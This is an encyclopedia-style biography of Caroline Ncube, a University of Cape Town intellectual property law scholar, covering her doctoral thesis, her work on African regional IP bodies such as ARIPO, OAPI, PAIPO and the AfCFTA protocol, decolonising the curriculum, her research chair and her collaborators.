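# Caroline Ncube, intellectual property law scholar at the University of Cape Town

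## Education and the path to a professorship, 1995–2017

Caroline Bongiwe Ncube is a Zimbabwean legal scholar and a professor of commercial law at the University of Cape Town (UCT). She studies intellectual property (IP), the legal rights over creations of the mind, and how African states can shape those rights to serve their own development. Since 2019 she has held a state-funded South African research chair in the subject.

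### IP law and the dispute over its design

In her inaugural lecture as a full professor, Ncube explained intellectual property law with examples from an ordinary morning (University of Cape Town, 2018). Copyright covers the articles and pictures in the newspaper, a trade mark covers the brand on the coffee, and patents probably cover the make-up of the multivitamin and the water-saving shower head. A patent gives an inventor control, for a limited time, over an invention that is new, not obvious and capable of industrial use. Copyright protects an original work once its author has put it in a fixed form, and it covers the expression but not the idea behind it. The law also protects trade secrets, which are confidential business information.

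People who create or finance such things generally want strong rights so that they can earn from them. People who use them want cheap access, whether to treat an illness, to study or to build the next invention. This conflict is sharper in developing countries, which do less research of their own and so gain less from rewarding inventors, while their citizens still pay the higher prices. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on IP, requires member states to meet minimum standards but leaves them some freedom in how they do so. Ncube wants each state to use that freedom for the public interest, which she defines as the development goals in its constitution, laws, policies and plans, so on her view no single model suits every country.

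In her doctoral thesis, *Intellectual property protection for e-commerce business methods in South Africa* (2011), Ncube disputed the claim by supporters of stronger protection that it attracts foreign investment and technology. She noted that the United States gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891. She also cited a 2011 index that ranked South Africa's IP system 21st of 129, well ahead of those of Brazil, Russia, India and China, yet South Africa drew only $1.3 billion of foreign investment in 2010, against $30.2 billion for Brazil. These figures show that strong rights do not guarantee investment. They give weaker support to her inference that weak rights do investment no marked harm, because the totals are not adjusted for the size of each economy and the five countries differ in far more than their patent laws.

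### Early career

Ncube earned her first law degree at the University of Zimbabwe in 1995, according to the directory African Scientists. She practised briefly as an attorney at Coghlan, Welsh & Guest, then completed a master's degree at Cambridge in 2000. She specialised there in IP law and company law, according to *Caroline Ncube* from Open African Innovation Research (Open AIR), a network that links scholars in Africa and Canada.

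Ncube became a lecturer in 2001. Before joining the University of Cape Town (UCT), she held posts at the University of Zimbabwe and at South Africa's University of the North, now the University of Limpopo, according to her UCT staff page, *Professor Caroline Ncube*. In 2002 she published an article on how Zimbabwean copyright law treated computer programs, a subject she returned to in her doctorate. She joined UCT's Department of Commercial Law in January 2005 and began the doctorate part-time that year.

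From 2007 to 2011 she also belonged to the African Copyright and Access to Knowledge project, whose members studied copyright and access to learning materials in eight African countries. She helped write its South African report. In *Protecting business methods in South Africa and Zimbabwe*, Ncube (2008) surveyed the patent and trade secret protection then available and found signs in the case law that courts would welcome comprehensive protection. Her thesis then focused on whether such protection was fair.

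### The doctoral thesis

Julian Kinderlerer, professor of IP law at UCT, supervised the thesis, which Ncube submitted in April 2011. Ncube defined an e-commerce business method as a process for running any part of a business partly or wholly through information and communications technology, but she confined herself to methods that run on the internet. For a guesthouse, these are the software that lets a guest search for a room, book it and pay. Such software is hard to classify in IP law because a programmer writes it as text, which copyright seems to cover, but its value lies in what it makes a computer do, and function is ordinarily a matter for patents.

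Ncube chose guesthouses because the South African government had made tourism, which contributed 8.3% of national output in 2006, a priority and had promised to support small firms. Small accommodation firms also mostly buy or commission their software, so she could examine the law from the software user's side. Few of them had gone fully online. She drew on a 2006 doctoral study by Tonderai Maswera, who surveyed tourism websites in South Africa and three other African countries. Of the 122 hotel and lodge sites, 72% took reservations, but only 31% of those accepted card payments. Ncube suggested that IP rights might be one cause, since they could make software expensive to buy and risky to imitate. This remained a conjecture because she gathered no new data. She found no published figures for the cost of IP litigation in South Africa, and noted that the prices of commissioned software are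 in confidential contracts.

She based her standard of fairness on the view that property rights are tools for social ends, the public interest as government policy defines it, and section 22 of the South African constitution, which gives citizens the right to choose a trade, occupation or profession. No court had applied section 22 in this way, so she worked through an example in which A runs a guesthouse and B holds a patent on a booking method. If A's business cannot run without the method, the two cannot agree on a licence, and the patent stops anyone from writing an equivalent, A could argue that the patent blocks a constitutional right. B would have no competing human right, because the Constitutional Court had held that IP protection is not a fundamental right.

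B's best answer is that other booking methods exist. A would reply that finding one means working through a thicket of overlapping patents and risking a lawsuit at each step. Ncube thought this reply likely to succeed. But her figures for the size of the thicket came from the United States, where inventors could patent business methods more easily than in Europe.

She then judged patents, copyright and trade secrets by the same test: whether the law is clear, whether it suits the way programmers work, and whether it leaves users with affordable software. Trade marks raised little difficulty, since they do not cover a program's functions, but patents raised a great deal. South Africa's patent office registered applications without examining their substance, so a weak patent stood until somebody paid to challenge it in court. The Patents Act excluded computer programs "as such", and no South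 African court had decided what those words meant. Copyright cost nothing to acquire, but the courts had not settled whether a rival infringes by copying a program's structure but not its text. Trade secrets were cheap and legally clear, but they kept source code, the human-readable text of a program, from other programmers, who then had to recreate what already existed.

Ncube turned these findings into a score out of six, with higher scores for less fair results. She gave patents and copyright six each and trade secrets three, and classed all three as inequitable. The scoring is less convincing than the argument behind it. She noted that copyright involves no cost or delay, and the same point counted in favour of trade secrets, so copyright should have scored five at most. The score for trade secrets was exactly at the limit she had set, which was half of the total.

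Some of her remedies needed Parliament to change the law. It could let competitors and public interest groups oppose a patent before the patent office grants it, which she preferred to full official examination because the office lacked the capacity. It could also permit reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to learn how it works, and write clearer rules on copying a program's structure. She thought courts should follow the British approach to software patents, which was stricter than that of the European Patent Office. She expected little from remedies that require a small firm to sue. Even an organised campaign group, Freedom to Innovate South Africa, announced in 2005 that it would challenge a Microsoft patent on word processing but never filed the case.

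Ncube rated open-source licensing as the most equitable route, and it needed no new law. Programmers could keep their copyright, let others read and adapt their code, and earn money from support, training and customisation. However, this approach depends on programmers choosing it, and one programmer's open licence does not protect against patents held by others.

A UCT press release, *UCT researcher seeks to boost tourism industry* (2011), summarised the thesis rather differently. In it, Ncube appears to endorse copyright for a method's descriptions and web pages, and trade secrets for its unpublished, non-core parts. The two differ partly in scope, because the thesis deals mainly with the working core of the software. But she had concluded in the thesis that both creators and users would be better off without trade secrets, and the thesis is the better guide to her view.

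In 2013, Ncube extended the argument beyond tourism in *Harnessing Intellectual Property for Development*, which drew partly on the thesis to propose a framework for national IP policies. The South African government was consulting the public on such a policy at the time. Ncube was by then an associate professor and deputy director of UCT's IP Unit, according to a conference biography from Open AIR.

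### Promotion to full professor

UCT made Ncube a full professor in 2016 through ad hominem ("to the person") promotion, in which the university raises an academic's rank based on their individual record, without waiting for a vacant chair. The ranks are lecturer, senior lecturer, associate professor and professor. UCT promoted 25 academics to professor in that round, and ten of them described their careers in the university's *New professors share journeys and reflections* (2016). One of the ten, the astronomer Patrick Woudt, listed the criteria as research, teaching, social responsibility and academic leadership.

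Ncube has said that when she joined UCT at 29, she set herself three goals to reach by the age of 40: a doctorate, a full professorship and a rating from the National Research Foundation, which grades researchers after peer review. She met them with six months to spare. She wrote the doctorate part-time with a full teaching load and graduated in June 2011. She kept publishing other research throughout, which she believed had helped her promotion considerably. She said she would have finished the doctorate faster with fewer classes, but as a non-citizen she did not qualify for the completion funding that would have bought out some of her teaching. In the thesis acknowledgements, however, she thanks the law faculty and UCT's Emerging Researchers' Programme, among others, for funding some time away from teaching.

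That programme also ran workshops she valued, gave her a mentor, Lyn Holness of the research office, and paid part of the cost of an eight-week residence for doctoral candidates at York University in Toronto in 2008, where she did much of the hardest work on her thesis. As head of the Department of Commercial Law from 2014 to 2016, she worked with an executive coach from the vice-chancellor's office. By the time she was promoted, she had completed her first monograph, on regional cooperation in African IP law. In 2017 she served as the law faculty's deputy dean for postgraduate studies.

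### Decolonising the IP curriculum

From 2015, students across South Africa pressed their universities to decolonise what they taught. In *Decolonising Intellectual Property Law in Pursuit of Africa's Development*, Ncube (2016) asked what this meant for her own field. In her view, the laws left behind by colonial rule still furthered colonial interests, and newer foreign ones, long after that rule had formally ended. She proposed imagining the law a country would have if it had developed around the national public interest. For her, decolonising IP law meant moving the existing rules towards that imagined law through "calibration", the fitting of each country's rules to its own conditions and aims. She placed the idea in the same tradition as earlier arguments from the public interest and human rights, including her own.

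Teaching matters because domestic reform often fails. Ncube blamed pressure from developed countries and multinational industries, but also a local IP profession that firmly believes IP drives economic growth. Today's students will become the officials who draft laws and the delegates who negotiate treaties, so a law school should ask what it teaches, from whose perspective, and who teaches it.

Her example was a postgraduate course, "IP Law, Development and Innovation", which Open AIR was developing and UCT had piloted since 2015. The 12-week course kept patents and copyright on the syllabus, alongside modules on globalisation, agriculture, traditional knowledge, communal trade marks and the South African statute on IP from publicly funded research. The larger change was that each module drew on case studies from Open AIR's research in nine African countries between 2011 and 2014, so students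 learned the law through African evidence. The network planned to publish the syllabus free under an open licence, and other institutions could use all or part of it and set their own assessments.

Ncube reported very positive evaluations from students and the external examiner, but she gave no figures and was describing her own network's project. UCT's lecturers taught the pilot, though she hoped to bring in the case-study researchers if money allowed.

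She wrote that some people associate decolonisation with a violent return to a pre-colonial state and the rejection of every development with a colonial link. She called this a misperception and tentatively traced it to the anti-colonial theorist Frantz Fanon. Her model was the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who, as she read him, wanted to put Africa at the centre of African education rather than shut Europe out. She added that the idea was not new. African governments had argued for years at the World Trade Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization that IP rules should serve development.

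Other scholars have wanted to go further. Ntando Sindane, then a law lecturer at the University of the Free State, wanted to change the theories underlying the subject as well as the cases and readings. In *Morena Mohlomi le Badimo*, Sindane (2020) contrasted the teachings of Mohlomi, mentor to the Basotho king Moshoeshoe I, with the standard theory that IP rights exist to provide incentives, and used African ideas of communal authorship to question copyright's concept of the author. Ncube played down the fear of violence, but Sindane argued that removing a long-standing order from the centre is inevitably violent to both coloniser and colonised. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reported that a 2025 book, *Decolonising Intellectual Property Law*, calls for rebuilding the field from the ground up.

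Dladla (2025), in *African Approaches to Intellectual Property*, made a more pointed criticism of Ncube's use of the word "decolonisation", comparing it with that of the IP scholar Ruth Okediji. Dladla argued that Okediji's use revives the radical debates of the 1970s on the right to development, with the aim of undoing the imperial side of international law, while Ncube's separates the literal decolonisation of 1955 to 1975 from its historical circumstances. Ncube's 2016 essay gives this reading some support. The calibration she recommends stays within the minimum standards that states have agreed, and she asks African negotiators to win more room within those standards, not to abolish them.

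## Research on African intellectual property law and regional cooperation, from 2012

An African government that wants to fit IP law to its own conditions has to consider the World Trade Organization's minimum standards and, in most cases, the rules of regional bodies it belongs to, which grant IP rights or write IP policy. In 2012 the African Union (AU), the continent's political organisation, released a draft statute for another such body. Ncube spent much of the next decade studying these bodies and how much freedom they leave their members.

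### One patent application, two systems

Two regional organisations deal only with IP. The African Regional Intellectual Property Organization (ARIPO), based in Harare, had 21 mainly English-speaking member states in May 2022. The African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI, its French initials) serves mainly French-speaking states. In the 2023 edition of her main book, *Intellectual Property Law in Africa*, Ncube describes ARIPO's method as harmonisation, which brings national laws closer together but lets them differ. OAPI has chosen unification, which gives every member the same law.

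Suppose a Ghanaian firm invents a solar grain dryer. Under ARIPO's rules, it can file one application, in Harare or at Ghana's patent office, and name the countries where it wants protection, such as Ghana, Kenya and Zambia. ARIPO checks the paperwork, then examines whether the dryer meets the usual tests for a patent. If it does, each named country has six months to reply that the patent would not be valid on its territory. If Kenya objects, the firm can amend the application or ask Kenya to treat it as a national one. Once ARIPO grants the patent, it has the same effect as a national patent in each country that accepted it. National law there governs infringement and compulsory licences, by which a state lets someone else use an invention without the owner's consent.

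The firm would not name countries in an OAPI application. It could file directly with OAPI or through the ministry of a member state such as Senegal, which would have five days to forward the application. The filing would count as a national filing in every member state. A grant covers all member states, and none decides separately, because they share the Bangui Agreement of 1977, whose annexes apply directly as law. If OAPI refused the application, the firm could appeal only to OAPI's High Commission of Appeal, whereas an applicant refused by ARIPO can still pursue a national application.

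OAPI's system is simpler for firms but gives governments less flexibility. Compulsory licences under its patent rules do not extend to imports, which is stricter than TRIPS requires. A member with no drug factory therefore cannot use such a licence to import generic medicines, and it cannot change the rule alone. OAPI and ARIPO are also converging on a European model. OAPI used to exclude computer programs from patents outright, but a revision its members adopted in 2015 excludes them only "as such", the phrase in European and ARIPO law that Ncube had struggled with in her doctoral thesis. The revised patent rules were still not in force in March 2023.

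Overlapping memberships complicate this further. Africa has about 14 regional economic communities, which are trade blocs, and many states belong to more than one. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the East African Community and the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) have each written an IP policy, and the Southern African Development Community (SADC) adopted an IP framework in 2018. Zambia belongs to ARIPO, COMESA and SADC, so its officials have to reconcile three sets of regional commitments or guidance before turning to national priorities. ECOWAS has a different problem, because a common policy has to work in Ghana, an ARIPO member that can refuse a regional patent, in Senegal, an OAPI member that cannot, and in Nigeria, which belongs to neither organisation.

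### The Pan-African Intellectual Property Organization

The AU's answer was a continental body, the Pan-African Intellectual Property Organization (PAIPO). A meeting of African states recommended it in May 2006, and the AU's heads of state endorsed the work in January 2007. The AU's scientific commission (AU STRC), which led the project, argued in *Pan African Intellectual Property Organization (PAIPO)* that Africa needed far-reaching changes in IP that the existing organisations could not deliver, because neither covered the whole continent.

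The 2012 draft statute gave PAIPO power to register patents and similar rights, which would have duplicated the work of ARIPO and OAPI. Neither had been consulted early on, and both opposed the plan. Critics circulated a petition, and the law professor Brook Baker called the proposal "a terrible idea", while others warned against condemning a continental body too quickly. Afro-IP (2012), a blog on African IP law, published a letter from Sara Moyo of a Zimbabwean law firm, who wanted the money spent on helping Africans create and sell IP through the existing bodies.

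Ncube and Laltaika (2013) examined the draft statute in detail in *A New Intellectual Property Organisation for Africa?* To them, its emphasis on effective IP systems and fighting piracy suggested that it was written for right holders, with too little thought for users. They also objected that it left out the Development Agenda of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which African states had fought for. The agenda, adopted in 2007, is a set of 45 recommendations that treat IP as a means to development. Ncube and Laltaika also considered PAIPO the wrong body to handle registration.

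Ncube followed the project on Afro-IP, on the site infojustice and on her own page, "The PAIPO watch". She often had to piece together what was happening from incomplete information. AU science ministers discussed the draft in Brazzaville in November 2012, but the only official account available was a press release that did not mention PAIPO, and reports conflicted over whether the plan had been shelved or was going ahead. In a post that opened "PAIPO is dead! Long live PAIPO!", Ncube guessed that the ministers had kept the idea but sent back the text. AU records, which she cited in her later book, confirm this.

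In April 2014, ARIPO and OAPI publicly asked to remain the only regional registrars of IP rights and raised the possibility of merging with each other. By then, the drafters had dropped PAIPO's registration role. The AU chose Tunisia to host PAIPO that June and adopted the statute on 31 January 2016. Eight days later, Ncube (2016), in *PAIPO & Agenda 2063*, could report only that the summit's decisions were still unpublished. She compared following PAIPO to bird watching, since both take patience and the movements are easy to miss. According to the AU's timetable, PAIPO would start work in 2018 and be fully functional by 2023.

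Ncube had mixed feelings about the final statute. It gives PAIPO 18 functions, among them bringing IP standards closer together and helping governments write policy. It affirms the Development Agenda and mentions human rights, but only in the preamble, and it omits the flexibilities in TRIPS that help states obtain medicines. She regretted the removal of an earlier draft's list of objectives, which would have guided later interpretation. The statute keeps a Board of Appeal, which made sense when PAIPO was going to register patents, but Ncube found it hard to think what disputes the board would now hear. She wanted PAIPO to begin with policy advice and training and to take on more only later.

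The statute needs 15 ratifications to enter into force. PAIPO was supposed to be fully functional in 2023, but by March of that year six states (Chad, Comoros, Ghana, Guinea, Sierra Leone and Tunisia) had signed the statute and none had ratified it. Ncube described the initiative as stalled.

### The case for loose cooperation

Ncube had set out her general position in the first edition of the book, *Intellectual Property Policy, Law and Administration in Africa*. Routledge published it on 29 October 2015, although some library catalogues list it as Ncube (2016), and UCT held the launch in April 2016. According to the University of Cape Town's *Book Launch* (2016), it was the first title on Africa, and by an African, in its Routledge series. In the book, Ncube (2015) argued that only the public interest of each state concerned can justify harmonisation. A gain for the continent as a whole,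 or for companies that file patents in many countries, would not be enough.

To decide what the public interest is, Ncube borrows a test from the economist Lok Sang Ho. A government should choose the policy that would best serve an imaginary person who could be anyone in society. The test is meant to filter out vested interests, and she uses a South African case to show why that matters. In early 2014 the press reported a proposal that drug companies should work with an American lobbying firm, behind a local "front man", to shape the country's new IP policy. The health minister called the plan genocide, the industry association disowned it, and the government adopted a policy in 2018. People who apply the test can still disagree about whether the imaginary person gains more from cheap medicine now or from a local drug industry in 20 years.

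Her second ground is the diversity of African states. In 2021 the United Nations classed 33 of the AU's 55 members as least developed countries. TRIPS exempts such countries from most of its obligations until July 2034, and from granting or enforcing drug patents until January 2033. A uniform continental law could take those exemptions away from countries that still need them. Ncube points out that this has already happened in OAPI, where most members are least developed countries but adopted TRIPS standards early. She criticises both organisations for following UPOV 1991, an international convention that gives plant breeders strong rights, when the AU had its own model law that paid more attention to African farming.

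According to Isiko Štrba's *On Intellectual Property Cooperation and the Public Interest in Africa* (2016), Ncube recommended that PAIPO spend its first ten years on fairly loose cooperation, modelled on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members keep their own IP laws. Tighter harmonisation could follow, perhaps along the lines of the European Union or the South American bloc MERCOSUR. In the meantime, she recommended that PAIPO work closely with ARIPO and OAPI and respect their mandates.

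Isiko Štrba, a specialist in copyright and development, strongly recommended the book to students and policymakers. But she found it awkward that the plan makes PAIPO's success depend on two organisations that, on Ncube's own evidence, had done little for the public interest. Nwauche (2018), a law professor at the University of Fort Hare, reviewed the book in the *South African Intellectual Property Law Journal*, which Ncube co-edits. In a 2003 article that Ncube cites, he had criticised OAPI's patent rules for giving owners control over imports, including essential medicines.

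Other scholars have wanted more and faster integration. Tshimanga Kongolo argued in 2000 for one uniform IP system for the whole of Africa, and Adebambo Adewopo proposed in 2003 that ARIPO and OAPI combine their trade mark systems. Integration would let small offices with few trained examiners share the work, and let applicants protect an invention or a brand across many more countries with one filing. Poor states most need these savings. Ncube accepts the advantages but sees two obstacles to a general merger. The two bodies' laws differ in substance, and one system binds all its members while the other lets them choose. The divide between common law and civil law countries adds to the difficulty.

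Plant breeders' rights offer a rough test of the disagreement. ARIPO has a looser structure than OAPI but adopted a protocol on the same UPOV model, so loose cooperation does not guarantee rules that suit African farmers. But ARIPO's members could stay out. By January 2023 only three had joined the protocol, one fewer than it needed to take effect, while OAPI's version had applied to all its members since 2006. On this evidence, the advantage of Ncube's approach is that a state can decline a bad rule, though good rules also take longer to start.

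Legal freedom also helps a state less if the state cannot use it. Ncube gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Biolyse sought a compulsory licence in Canada to make a generic version of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for Bolivia. TRIPS allows such licences for export, but the attempt stalled. Countries without their own manufacturers may therefore benefit from sharing production as well as legal standards.

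### The second edition and the free trade area

The 2023 edition of Ncube's book differs from the first mainly because of new African IP law. Ncube changed the title, updated the law to 1 March 2023, and covered the final PAIPO statute and SADC's framework. She also added a chapter on the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) agreement, which 46 states had ratified by then. The AU adopted the agreement's IP protocol in February 2023.

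Ncube discloses in the preface that she was on the drafting teams for both the protocol and the SADC framework, and that she left out confidential information. Her largely favourable account is therefore a participant's, although the drafters' text was only a starting point for the states that negotiated the final version.

Under the protocol's central trade rule, regional exhaustion, an owner who has sold a product in one member country can no longer use IP rights to stop people reselling it in another. Without this rule, a trade mark or patent could block the trade that the agreement is supposed to open up. The protocol also requires states to ensure, within the treaties they have signed, that their patent law does not hinder access to medicines and vaccines. It allows them to take whatever action they consider necessary to protect essential public health interests in an emergency, and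 calls for regional cooperation on producing medicines. It permits but does not require states to act on new technologies.

The negotiators left most of the detail to annexes they had not yet written. Ncube defends this as a sensible way to build on existing law without copying it. During the drafting, she and other scholars wanted the preamble to name the human rights and other instruments behind it, but the view prevailed that any such list would soon need revising. She is also more open to integration in the chapter than her ten-year plan might suggest. She writes that national, regional and continental rules together make a fragmented system, and that a continental market is a good reason to consolidate them.

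The protocol's annexes will determine whether this leaves states the freedom Ncube wants. The protocol also provides for an AfCFTA IP office but leaves its powers to the annexes, so in 2023 Ncube could not tell whether the office's work would overlap with that of ARIPO and OAPI. By then the AU had adopted two instruments that each provide for a continental IP body, but neither body was operating. The protocol was to enter into force 30 days after the 22nd ratification.

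### Indigenous knowledge

The protocol also provides for an annex on traditional knowledge, folklore and genetic resources. Ncube has worked on this subject for years, in book chapters and a volume she co-edited, *Indigenous Knowledge & Intellectual Property*.

Ordinary IP law is poorly suited to traditional knowledge. For example, a community may have treated wounds with the same plant for generations. ARIPO grants patents only for inventions that are new worldwide, and a remedy known to the whole community would probably fail that test. The application must also name an inventor, but many people improved the remedy over a long time. Even if the community obtained a patent, it would expire after 20 years, and anyone could then use knowledge that the community regards as its own for as long as the community exists. Copyright would protect a written description of the treatment but not the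 treatment itself. Ncube makes the general point that small, gradual improvements in traditional and informal settings often don't meet the criteria for protection.

She favours sui generis protection, a separate type of right designed for the purpose. Her example is ARIPO's Swakopmund Protocol on traditional knowledge and folklore, in force since 2015, which she calls a commendable development in a chapter otherwise critical of both ARIPO and OAPI. By her account, OAPI had no equivalent in force. However, only eight ARIPO states had joined the protocol by January 2023, so a community whose members live in two countries may have a right in only one of them. Ncube therefore welcomed the decision to make the AfCFTA annex compulsory, especially since global negotiations had gone on for so long.

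A separate right requires someone to decide who speaks for a community and what happens when two communities hold the same knowledge. Protection with no fixed end also takes material out of common use permanently, which is hard to reconcile with the free flow of knowledge that Ncube defends elsewhere. Her public interest test at least explains why she treats the cases differently. She judges each kind of right by its effect on creators, users and society, so she can support different levels of protection for a village's medicine and a textbook.

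### Copyright, languages and disability

Ncube mostly sympathizes with readers in her work on textbooks. She grounds her work on copyright in constitutional rights, and has studied people who read neglected languages and people with disabilities, both of whom the market serves poorly.

A translation normally needs the copyright owner's permission. If a science textbook exists only in English, the owner may see no profit in translating it into a smaller African language whose readers have little money. A local publisher or charity might be willing to translate it, but would first have to find the owner, negotiate and pay. Copyright then keeps the book from readers the owner never meant to sell to. In Ncube's view, constitutional rights can decide the outcome when the interests of owners and users conflict, and the relevant right for learning materials is the right to a basic education.

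A blind student who owns a printed book may still need a braille or audio version, and making one means copying the work. The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 requires copyright exceptions for people who are blind, visually impaired or otherwise unable to read print, and the AfCFTA protocol commits its parties to comply with the treaty. Ncube's research covers a wider group, including people with cognitive, hearing and physical disabilities. The treaty applies to printed works, so it does not help a deaf student who needs captions on a recorded lecture, for instance.

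The law offers two main remedies. An exception lets people copy or adapt a work without the owner's permission, but TRIPS allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. A braille copy that no publisher sells should easily meet these conditions. A translation is harder to justify, because the owner can argue that a market too small today may grow. The other remedy is a compulsory licence, which Ncube thinks people too often overlook in copyright. It would let a local publisher publish the translation without the owner's consent, in return for a fee.

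## The research chair, collaborators and public roles since 2019

Ncube wrote the 2023 edition of her book while holding a research chair funded by the South African state. The chair gave her a team and, from 2019, a formal duty to train other researchers in the subject.

### How the chair works

South Africa's science department set up the South African Research Chairs Initiative (SARChI) in 2006, and the National Research Foundation (NRF) manages it. According to the NRF's *SARChI Framework Guide* (2017), the government had concluded in its strategies that a shortage of highly skilled people was holding back the economy. SARChI therefore funds professorships to attract strong researchers to South African universities, or keep them there, so that they can train others. The grant can go towards the holder's salary, fellowships and bursaries for the team, and running costs.

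Tier 1 chairs are for researchers recognised internationally as leaders in their field, and tier 2 chairs are for established researchers who could gain that recognition within five to ten years. According to Wikipedia's *South African Research Chairs*, holders can renew a chair for up to 15 years in total if they pass a review every five years. Under the University of Cape Town's *NRF SARChI 5 Year Review Process Flow* (2026), holders gather information on their supervision, the students they have funded and their research, and a subject librarian helps them compile a report on the chair's impact.

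Ncube won her chair at tier 2 under a 2018 call for research in priority areas of South Africa's National Development Plan. Her first term ran from 2019 to 2023. Her second, at tier 1, runs from 2024 to 2028, and the 15-year limit would allow a third, to 2033.

The national plan for which the chair was created aims to eliminate poverty and reduce inequality by 2030. The University of Cape Town lists the chair's priorities as employment, education and innovation. The chair's training record is easier to measure than any effect of its research on unemployment. According to a list kept by the university, 22 students completed IP research under Ncube's supervision or co-supervision between 2019 and 2026. Ten earned doctorates, 11 earned master's degrees, and one wrote an undergraduate research paper. The doctoral subjects include music royalties in Kenya, technology transfer in Tanzania, and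 gender and traditional knowledge in Zambia. Only one of the ten doctoral titles names South Africa alone, so the chair has in practice trained people to work on African IP law more widely.

Ncube served again as the law faculty's deputy dean for postgraduate studies from January to June 2019. She was also interim head of the Department of Commercial Law, which she had headed once before, from February to December 2022.

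### The case for openness

The chair's funding also helped Ncube finish *Science, Technology & Innovation and Intellectual Property* (2021). She wrote that all her academic work had pointed to this book. In it, she asked how African states could use science policy and IP law together for development. She wanted governments to write both to serve the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan.

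The AU's leaders had already adopted a ten-year science strategy in 2014. The strategy's first two priorities were ending hunger and controlling disease, and it encouraged each state to spend at least 1% of national output on research and development. AU officials reported in 2019 that spending had risen but was still below that target. They also complained that PAIPO, the planned continental IP body, was not yet operating, and blamed this for a lack of activity in IP management and technology transfer.

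Ncube proposed "openness", which means letting other people read, use and build on knowledge. It includes open access to publications, open data, open-source software and open science. She divided it into ideological, legal, technical and operational dimensions. For a set of crop data, these would roughly mean a reason to share it, a licence that permits reuse, a file format that others can open, and somebody to maintain it. The idea extends her doctoral thesis, in which she rated open-source licensing the fairest way to protect software. She did not propose abolishing IP, and open licences depend on it because only a copyright owner can set the terms on which others may copy.

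Her main example came from the COVID-19 pandemic. Africa relied on outside suppliers for more than 94% of its medicines and medical equipment, according to the book's foreword by Faizel Ismail, a former South African ambassador to the World Trade Organization (WTO). When the pandemic began, developed countries restricted exports of medicines and protective equipment. In June 2020 the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) held an innovation challenge alongside an investment forum, which Ncube attended. The entries included protective equipment, medical devices and contact tracing tools, and she used some of them in her discussion of proprietary and open approaches to protective equipment and ventilators.

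The choice affects how fast a design can spread. Suppose an engineer in Nairobi designs a cheap ventilator and keeps the rights. A workshop in Lusaka must find her, negotiate a licence and perhaps pay for drawings she has kept secret. If she publishes the design under an open licence, the workshop can start at once and share its improvements, though it still needs parts, money and a regulator's approval. Competition entries are early evidence, since many designs that do well in competitions never reach a hospital.

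Openness has a further limit in medicine, where a published patent or paper rarely contains everything a manufacturer needs to know. Ncube cited a draft United Nations code that defines technology transfer as passing on the systematic knowledge needed to make a product, which selling the product does not do. In a 2025 article with Kolawole and Jeremy de Beer, she later examined the difficulties of technology transfer at South Africa's mRNA vaccine hub, a project meant to give poorer countries the ability to make such vaccines.

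The book also covers India and South Africa's October 2020 request for a temporary waiver of parts of TRIPS. In June 2022, after the book came out, WTO members agreed on a much narrower measure for vaccine patents. Ncube had placed more hope in African rules, and presented the planned AfCFTA protocol on IP as a blueprint for states adapting their own laws.

Ntando Sindane, whose own ideas on decolonising IP go further than Ncube's, reviewed the book in 2022 in *A Critical Discourse on the Relationship Between Science, Technology, Innovation*. He praised its clear definitions and its explanation of the treaties, but wanted a stronger critique of the colonial and capitalist foundations of the global IP system. He also wanted the state, rather than companies, to lead in shaping IP law. His criticism describes the book fairly, since Ncube works mainly with existing treaties and institutions.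 Sindane completed a doctorate on ancestors and copyright under her supervision in 2024. If he had already begun it when he wrote the review, his praise should count for a little less, though he was evidently free to disagree with her.

The book argues for more openness than its own licence allows. Anyone may copy and share the text for non-commercial purposes, but publishing an adaptation, including a translation, requires permission. A charity that wanted to publish it in Swahili would therefore face the same obstacle that Ncube describes in her work on neglected languages. She thanked the publisher, Juta, for its help in making the book open access, and Juta may have agreed to do so only on these stricter terms.

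Ncube contributed to two later volumes on related subjects, mainly as an editor. She edited *The Internet, Development, Human Rights and the Law in Africa* (2023) with Danwood Chirwa, and the *Elgar Companion to Intellectual Property and the Sustainable Development Goals* (2024) with Bita Amani and Matthew Rimmer. She cites both as evidence that her work has turned towards human rights, the SDGs and new technology.

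### Open AIR and the informal sector

Ncube does much of her research on innovation with Open AIR, which she joined when it began in 2011 and now co-leads. In 2021 she served on its steering committee with de Beer, Erika Kraemer-Mbula, Chidi Oguamanam, Nagla Rizk, Isaac Rutenberg and Tobias Schonwetter. The network's funding came mainly from Canada, through the International Development Research Centre, the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council and a scholarship programme.

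The network's members study how people innovate in African conditions, often in the informal sector, among unregistered traders, repairers and small manufacturers. A welder might alter a maize mill so that it jams less often, but the change may be too small for a patent, and an application could cost more than she earns from it. Her neighbours will probably copy the change without paying her, which spreads the benefit. Official statistics also leave out such changes. Ncube noted in her 2021 book that African countries rank lowest on overall innovation scores, and that registered IP rights fail to capture innovation by individuals, Indigenous communities and small informal firms. The low scores therefore partly reflect what the indices count, although low research spending is also a weakness.

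Collective rights are one possible response. Charlene Musiza, a postdoctoral fellow under Ncube's chair, proposed in a 2025 policy brief that the South African government help small businesses form industrial clusters and share certification or collective marks. Furniture makers, for instance, could keep their own workshops but agree on a quality standard and sell under one mark. This would help with marketing more than invention, because a mark protects a name but doesn't stop others from copying a chair's design. It would also suit registered firms better than informal ones, since somebody has to own the mark and enforce the standard.

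Ncube has worked with her closest collaborators on several projects. She edited a 2023 volume on artificial intelligence and African law with Rutenberg, Desmond Oriakhogba and Schonwetter, an associate professor at UCT. In 2025 Schonwetter convened the course on IP, development and innovation that Ncube had described in 2016 as a model for a decolonised curriculum. Oriakhogba completed his doctorate under Ncube in 2019, on whether competition law could improve the regulation of the societies that collect copyright royalties in South Africa and Nigeria. He then became a postdoctoral researcher at the chair and checked the references for her 2021 book. He later edited *Intellectual Property Rights and Sustainable Development Goals in Africa* (2025) with Musiza and Sand Mba.

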